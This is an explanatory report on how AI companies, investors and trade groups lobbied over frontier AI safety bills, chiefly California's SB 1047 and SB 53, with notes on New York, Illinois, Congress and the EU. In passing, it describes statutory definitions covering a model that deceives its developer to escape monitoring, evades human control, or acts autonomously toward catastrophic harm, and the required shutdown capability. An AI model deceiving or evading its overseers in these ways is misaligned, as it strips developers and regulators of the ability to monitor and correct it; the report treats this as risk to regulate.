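# How industry lobbying has shaped the fate of frontier AI safety bills

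## What is a frontier AI safety bill, and how can companies influence one?

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that would place safety duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone release a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack without human supervision. California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first bill at state or national level to focus on extreme risks from these models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Legislators in New York, Illinois, Michigan, Massachusetts and the US Congress have since written their own bills, and the European Union included comparable duties in the AI Act it adopted in 2024.

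AI companies, investors and trade associations lobbied on all the main measures, some against and some in favour. The American laws that passed are much lighter than SB 1047 was. Lobbying may explain this, but so may the doubts of governors and legislators, and the two are hard to separate.

### What the bills regulate

Most AI laws regulate a particular use of AI, such as hiring, political advertising or chatbots for children, and a company that avoids that use has no duties under the law. A frontier bill regulates the developer of the model, whose duties begin before anyone has put the model to a particular use. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this internal use, by default every three months, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California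 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually set a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, called a FLOP threshold. In SB 53, it is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A computing cluster performing 10^19 operations per second would reach that total in about 116 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Epoch AI placed around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, a range in which the EU's strictest duties already apply. These counts are estimates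 and probably incomplete, because developers seldom publish their training figures.

The state laws impose their heavier duties only on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would still have to report dangerous incidents but would not have to publish a full safety plan.

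Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it is material and foreseeable, and if the frontier model would help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count.

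The main duty is to have a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A framework might commit a company to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the model's safeguards pass a stated test. Leading developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, so a company breaks the law if it ignores its own plan.

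In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its framework or the law. Under Illinois's SB 315, for example, an independent auditor will read a company's unredacted documents each year from 2028 and report whether the company has substantially complied. The developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

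An incident report notifies the government that something dangerous has happened or may be about to happen. A developer must file one if its model deceives it to escape monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell Illinois. The limit is 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

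Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress in June 2026, would have preempted a California law that makes AI developers post summaries of their training data, according to an explanatory note from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors. A moratorium goes further by forbidding states to make or enforce AI laws for a number of years, even if Congress passes nothing to replace them.

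### Where a bill can change or die

The legislator who carries a bill controls its first draft, but seldom writes it alone. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing it and helping to draft and promote it. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Companies also supply text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a model transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to lawmakers. In Washington, lobbyists can even take part in talks over a draft. When Reuters described a Senate draft in September 2026 that would let the government block unsafe models, its sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

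In committee, the chair decides whether and when members take up a bill, and the members can amend it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Committees that review a bill's cost can also rewrite its substance. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* describes how this happened in 2024 to a California bill that would have fined social media companies for harming children. Before letting the bill through, the state Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and made the legal test harder to meet, closely following Meta's recommendations. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, withdrew it and said that its opponents had deliberately targeted the appropriations stage. Frontier AI bills go through the same committees.

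Bills pass on the floor by majority vote, and a loud campaign against a bill can fail there. A California Senate analysis of SB 1047 listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters, but the legislature still passed it. The US Senate is a partial exception because most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

Once a bill passes the legislature, the governor decides whether to sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto but rarely do, so a company that has lost in both chambers needs to persuade only the governor's office. Even the threat of a veto can stop a bill. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, effectively killed a broad AI bill in 2024 by saying he would veto it. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors as a condition of signing, and the legislature enacts them afterwards as a chapter amendment. The legislature passed the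 RAISE Act, New York's frontier bill, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until 31 December to negotiate. Only a handful of people had a say at that stage, because the public votes were over.

After a bill becomes law, the legislature can still amend it, and a higher level of government can override it. The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause would most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company whose lobbying fails in a state can therefore lobby Congress instead. In July 2026 the sponsors followed the draft with a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes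 as a single national standard with duties that increase with the size of the developer.

In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree on the text. No single official can veto it. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are broadly worded, and the practical details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted after the act passed. Companies therefore had a second round of lobbying, over the details the act had left vague. CSIS reports that one of the sharpest disputes in this round was over outside evaluation of models.

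### How companies press their case

Most directly, a company's lobbyist can meet with a legislator or an aide and hand over replacement wording. Staff have little time and often lack technical knowledge, so if the wording is usable, they are likely to keep at least part of it. Companies can also seek changes publicly through letters and testimony, which leave a record of what they asked for and when. After Wiener amended SB 1047 in response to industry comments, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

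Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without using their own names. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act. The Chamber of Progress, another industry coalition, dismissed SB 1047 as "based on science fiction fantasies". An association can also be blunter than a member that says it favours reasonable regulation, as Google, OpenAI and Meta all did while opposing SB 1047.

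Advertising and text-message campaigns appeal directly to voters, usually asking them to call or write to their representative's office. These campaigns can make opposition look broad, and a legislator cannot easily tell how many of the callers would have cared without prompting. Election spending can influence legislators over a longer period. In 2025, AI executives and investors, and separately Meta, began funding super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. This money can influence a bill even if nobody mentions the bill, provided legislators expect the money to be spent against them.

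### What disclosure rules reveal

Public records show only part of this activity. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports that give the total amount spent or earned, the names of the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the bills they worked on. The reports do not divide the total among the bills, and filers need not state whether the client was for or against each one. If a company reports spending $5 million in a quarter and lists twenty bills, including one on frontier AI, it may have spent most of the money on that bill or almost none. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying for a client or employer need not register as lobbyists, and the federal totals mostly exclude advertising aimed at the public.

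California's quarterly reports have a similar gap. They list the bills lobbied on and the total payments, but not the amount spent on each bill. They are still good evidence of who took part. Reports of this kind showed that Meta and Snap lobbied on Lowenthal's social media bill, but they could not have shown that the amendments followed Meta's wishes. That requires comparing Meta's recommendations with the amended text.

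Organisations that lobby the EU institutions estimate their yearly lobbying costs, in broad bands, in a Transparency Register and list the laws they are trying to influence. Commissioners, their senior officials and members of the Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, so the European record of who met whom is better than the American one. But it has little on what they discussed, and it largely misses lobbying of national ministries in Paris or Berlin, even though the member governments hold one of the two votes on any law. Dated letters and successive drafts are therefore usually better evidence of influence than spending totals.

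### Who takes part, and what they want

It is common to speak of "industry" opposing AI regulation, but the companies have different things to lose.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would bear the duties these bills create. A law requiring a safety framework adds little work for a developer that already publishes one, and it binds the developer's rivals too. A law that creates new liability would be a greater burden. Google and Meta are large platforms that train frontier models, but they have other businesses to protect. SB 1047 would have required cloud providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, to monitor customers who train large models.

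Venture investors, who own stakes in many small companies that build on other firms' models, worry about precedent. Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would have "rippling consequences inside and outside of the USA". Start-up coalitions make the same case, although revenue thresholds now exempt nearly all their members from the main duties. University researchers and open-source groups objected that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, which they can't do once other people have downloaded copies.

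Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic gave the guarded approval quoted above, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed it without much enthusiasm. A year later, Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that supports a bill may still prefer light rules. Anthropic's own proposed framework was among the least strict of the nine that CSIS compared.

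Supporters of safety bills also have organisations and money. They include the three sponsors of SB 53, prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Many of the same civil society groups worked on both the American bills and the European code, and CSIS notes that some shared philanthropic funders. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute argued that the campaign against SB 1047 was out of proportion to public opinion, since polls showed broad support for AI safety rules. Opponents could reply that general poll questions are weak evidence of support for a particular bill. Safety groups do not back every safety bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one group's complaint that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of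 advanced AI.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Year | Core duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Test models and be able to shut them down | Vetoed |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable models (EU) | 2024 | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; duties apply from August 2025 |
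| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress) | 2025 | None for developers; a ten-year ban on state enforcement | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Law; in effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Law, after renegotiation; takes effect January 2027 |
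| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports and a yearly third-party audit | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (US House draft) | 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports and audits | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 2026 | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, scaled to developer size | Not passed |
| Senate draft | 2026 | Design models to prevent catastrophic risk; government may block release | Not passed |

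## Why did California's first bill, SB 1047, pass the legislature and then die by veto?

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, after Senator Wiener had substantially amended it to address industry criticism. The amendments won over few opponents, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His reasons only partly matched the ones companies had given him.

### What the bill required

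The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the bill would therefore have stopped covering some models above 10^26 operations. It also covered models fine-tuned from covered models, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have been adjusted for inflation, but only the legislature could have changed them otherwise.

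The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too.

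Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the framework, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, a ban that SB 53 does not include.

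Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft of a model, a serious failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm.

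SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on computing providers. The operator of a very large cluster, one capable of 10^20 operations per second, would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

The bill would have protected employees, including contractors and some unpaid advisers, from retaliation for reporting violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. The attorney general would have enforced the whole law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for the first violation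 and $30 million for later ones.

### Who supported and opposed it

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from its introduction in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. They had little effect on the state Senate, which passed it 32 to 1 in May. Start-up founders and venture investors began to speak out only around then. By July the dispute was so bitter that Wiener compared it to the gang war in *West Side Story* (Fortune, 2024).

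*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, lists 39 organisations in support and 19 opposed. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Other supporters included the Service Employees International Union's California council, AI safety research groups and some small AI companies. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had endorsed the bill by the start of July.

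The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. They also included associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and traffic-barricade firms, whose members were unlikely to train frontier models. No frontier developer was listed under its own name as a supporter or an opponent. Many start-ups joined the opposition over the summer.

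Industry's technical criticism was sometimes correct, but legislators did not always respond as it wanted. An early version of the bill exempted developers who could certify, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Committee staff agreed that the provision was confusing, and the committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to do the full risk assessment.

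### Were Andreessen Horowitz's objections right?

On 1 July Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused two prominent start-up investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, of misleading founders about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer. Part of the letter predicted damage to California's economy, and the rest discussed particular provisions. Wiener had already stated his position on most of them.

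Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, and therefore no start-ups. The firm replied that the thresholds would shift until they included start-ups, and the June text gave this objection some basis. Under that text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result whatever the cost, and officials could change that figure starting in 2027. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million in 2024, and the price was likely to fall.

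The firm's other evidence was weaker. It pointed out that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted the computing cost of one model, not a company's funding. It named three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold for models trained from scratch, as these were, was 10^26, and none of them had reached it. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model, but the June text put the duties on whoever did the original training or heavy fine-tuning.

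Committee staff had noticed a more serious problem with fine-tuning. If others fine-tuned a model below the threshold, its original developer stayed responsible for the result. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas GPT-4's training had used 13 trillion by one leaked estimate. The bill would have required a developer to guarantee its model against changes that almost anyone could afford to make, and the staff doubted that this was possible.

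The bill required a senior officer to submit a yearly certificate of compliance, including an assessment of the harms the model might cause, under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener correctly called this false, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath and an honest mistake is not a crime. Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded this, but it was right that the bill created criminal liability and that officers would have to swear to uncertain predictions. Their lawyers would probably have told them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. The firm was wrong to imply that officers had to swear the oath before release, since the first certificate was due within 30 days afterwards.

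**Civil liability.** Wiener argued that people could already sue a developer under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for harm. He said SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety work and a catastrophe followed. Andreessen Horowitz's description was closer to the text of the bill, which created new duties with their own fines and let the attorney general act on an imminent threat, before any catastrophe. The firm was less convincing on existing law, because the rule it cited bars negligence claims only for purely economic losses where a contract governs the relationship. That rule would not prevent the family of someone killed in an attack from suing.

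SB 1047 required safety frameworks to give "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only guidance was that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm fairly called the phrase too vague to follow, and Wiener had already invited critics to suggest better wording. The firm's objection to the definition of artificial intelligence mattered less. Wiener noted that the definition resembled the federal and European ones, and the computing threshold already excluded ordinary software.

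Wiener said the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The firm correctly pointed out that the text applied this limit to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, but not to covered models themselves. The difference was small in practice because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer didn't have to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a "kill switch" built into a model, but committee staff had explained in June that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model.

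**Open-source models.** Wiener listed several protections for developers who let anyone download their models, including a seat on the supervising board and an advisory committee. Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that none of these reduced anyone's duties, but its prediction that the committee's guidelines would become a further burden was speculative. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported his goals but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming open-source work. All three build or host open software and models but, unlike Andreessen Horowitz, had no investments to protect.

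The firm also caught an omission that Wiener never fixed. He had written that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, but the bill's definition of a developer did not include that condition, either in June or in the final text. Opponents would probably have raised this in court.

### What changed in August

Andreessen Horowitz proposed no replacement wording in its letter, and Wiener had complained in July that neither investor had sent him a detailed proposal. Anthropic (2024) did offer detailed changes, writing on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it could not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made every change on an itemised list.

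Anthropic's central proposal was to replace supervision with deterrence. Each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate the contents. If defects in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might prescribe the wrong ones. It accepted that courts would not blame a laptop maker for how a terrorist used its product, but argued that developers can train a model to refuse. The weakness of this approach is that the penalty comes after the disaster, when the damage may be irreversible and larger than the company could pay for.

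The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with major amendments. The table compares the earlier text, Anthropic's requests and the final bill.

| Issue | Before August | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Created | Abolish | Abolished; an existing agency takes some of its powers |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the framework | Largely as requested |
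| Enforcement before harm | Broad | Only for a missing or false framework, or an imminent catastrophe | Fines only for harm or imminent threat; court orders for any violation |
| Annual certificate | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury |
| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | At least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
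| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Direct employees only | Includes contractors |

The amendments also dealt with several of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints. They limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", which closed the gap the firm had found, set a minimum cost for fine-tuning, and removed the perjury clause. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in tort law, and the bill now listed four things for a court to consider, such as how a developer's framework compared with those of its rivals. Some vague terms survived, including the catch-all for other grave harms, and the bill never defined "mass casualties". One change may have been a mistake,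 because the bill, read literally, treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a covered model nor, in most cases, a derivative of one. That would have spared open-source developers much of the responsibility the committee staff had worried about, but it would also have left the cheapest route to a dangerous model outside the bill.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It expected companies like itself to manage compliance, but still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred and that the state could issue binding rules for auditors. It did not give the full support it had promised if all the changes it had requested were made. Anthropic also criticised the bill's supporters, arguing that opposition had grown partly because they "underrated"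 the importance of avoiding needless burdens until very late.

Anthropic's influence on the text is unusually easy to trace because its requests were specific, public and dated three weeks before the amendments. Others had asked for some of the same changes, including removing the perjury clause, so Anthropic's letter was not the only cause. The legislature also rejected several of Anthropic's requests. According to KQED, Wiener had told reporters that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak and was "not interested in passing a symbolic bill".

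### Why most opponents did not move

Most opponents objected to the bill's basic design, so no change to its details could satisfy them. The Chamber of Commerce complained in June that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Andreessen Horowitz argued similarly in August that American law had traditionally left software developers alone until their products reached consumers. A frontier safety bill has to reject that principle, because some of the dangers it addresses, such as model theft, can arise before release.

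Other companies wanted Congress to act instead. OpenAI argued for this in a letter on 21 August. Microsoft took no position on the bill but said it would prefer federal legislation. Improving the bill would do little for a company that objects to any state regulation.

Tactics probably mattered too. A company that endorses an amended bill gives up its chance of having no bill at all. Opponents knew that the governor had not committed himself, so they could accept the amendments in case the bill became law and keep asking for a veto. Anthropic was in a different position because it already had a safety framework and wanted its competitors to have one.

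Prominent Democrats joined the opposition in the same weeks. On 7 August Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views but felt obliged to this time. He replied within four days, disputing several of her claims. On 15 August she and seven other California members of Congress sent Newsom a letter expressing serious concerns. On 19 August House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

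Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported a suggestion that she opposed the bill to help her daughter, who might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it and told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". These statements meant that Newsom would have senior members of his own party on his side if he vetoed a Democratic senator's bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

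### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy's online voting record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 votes to 9, though the announcement from Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives 29 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so the summer's campaign had reduced its support in the Senate, but not by nearly enough to defeat it.

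SB 1047 passed the legislature partly because Wiener chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had standing among his colleagues. Assembly staff had also examined the industry's claims and told members that the requirements were "not onerous". The amendments then removed the provisions that were hardest to defend, above all the threat of prosecution. Members worried about start-ups could justify a yes vote by pointing to the $100 million threshold.

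The legislature never tried to override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short.

### What Newsom said, and what the lobbyists had said

Newsom hinted at a veto at a September conference held by the software company Salesforce, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. He began the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor, 2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then gave two main objections.

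One of Newsom's objections was that the bill ignored how people used a model. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that it did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in June. The objection is only partly accurate. The bill's duties did apply to a large model whatever its use, but they concerned critical harms, and a company running a customer service chatbot on someone else's model would have had none of these duties. The objection also fits this kind of risk poorly, because a general-purpose model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever people can access it, including in products that nobody would call high-risk.

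Newsom also objected that the bill covered too little. The Hill reported his concern that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Industry had argued nearly the opposite. Andreessen Horowitz mainly feared that the thresholds would fall and bring in smaller companies, which could have happened if the bill had been rewritten to meet Newsom's objection. Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 would have let officials update its computing threshold every year, a power the firm had attacked as unchecked discretion.

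Newsom rejected some of the lobbyists' arguments outright. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that California might need to legislate alone if Congress did not. He did not mention open-source models or the shutdown requirement, although the campaign against the bill had spent months on both. Wiener's office complained in reply that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

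The overlap is therefore limited to two points, the preference for regulating uses and the concern for California's industry. Neither proves that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom signed several bills on particular uses of AI that same month, including election deepfakes, so he may already have preferred regulating uses. A governor of California also has his own reasons to protect one of the state's most valuable industries. But prominent figures in both the industry and his party were telling him that the bill was a mistake, so he did not have to choose which of the two to trust.

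Spending figures cannot settle why SB 1047 passed and was then vetoed, because the state's lobbying reports don't show how much Google, or the opposition as a whole, spent on it. Google, which opposed the bill, reported a record $10.7 million for lobbying in California in a single quarter of 2024, but most of that money paid for advertising about a different bill, which would have made technology platforms pay news publishers.

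Newsom's choice of advisers also suggested whose criticism he took seriously. When he announced the veto, he said he would work on new safeguards with a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group's report became the starting point for Wiener's next bill.

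## How did SB 53 become law a year later?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Wiener had based the new bill on disclosure, dropping the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models and its fines for catastrophes. It also helped that, unlike in 2024, experts chosen by the governor had recommended much of the bill's content, and the governor's office joined the negotiations before the final votes.

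### What the expert report recommended

Fei-Fei Li led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, they called for more openness about how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, recounts the group's comparison of AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about the risks of their own products.

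The group thought disclosure alone was not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It recommended that outsiders evaluate models too, since they are more numerous and varied than a company's staff and have no commercial ties to the company. It also proposed legal protection, or "safe harbors", for these evaluators. The report gave less support to mandatory audits than committee staff later suggested, because evaluators test models, while the audits would check whether a company follows its own plan.

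Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. It favoured requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so voluntarily. It advised using computing power only as a first filter in deciding whom to regulate, and warned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models.

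Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the group had mostly recommended what Newsom had just vetoed, but had not seriously discussed legal liability. Wiener also left liability out of SB 53.

### How the bill grew in July

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May, and Wiener added frontier safety duties only in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that he announced them with the words "No liability". Around the same time, he wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions.

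The Assembly privacy committee then strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement. Its amendments of 16 July required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure that committee staff took from the transparency framework Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Developers would have to report imminent dangers within 24 hours and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The amendments also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, a change that later press coverage wrongly dated to September.

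### What legislators removed, and who asked

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill on 29 August without the audits. By the 2 September version, which is summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the revenue test had risen to $500 million. Dozens of further changes followed on 5 September. The privacy committee's staff wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It lists the changes and explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". It does not say who asked for each one, but trade associations' letters to the committee show who asked for some of them.

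| Provision | Text after the July amendments | Signed law | Who asked, on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Nobody named |
| Revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million | Nobody named; OpenAI wanted smaller firms exempted |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Nobody named; trade associations called even $1 million excessive |
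| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks | AI companies, according to a sponsor |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or injury follows | Nobody named |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by a state department | Trade associations |
| Exclusions from catastrophic risk | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, minor contributions to harm | Trade associations |

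The law most clearly matches the industry's requests in its definition of catastrophic risk. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations gave six examples of things the bill should leave out. Three became exclusions in the law: publicly available information, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and "federation operation", which apparently meant federal operations. The law still covers versions of the other three, which were blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. The coalition also objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers were covered, and legislators removed that power.

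The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It failed to remove the special whistleblower rules or to win a 60-day period for correcting violations before a fine. The July amendments had given developers 30 days to correct the least serious violations, but the signed law gives them no such period.

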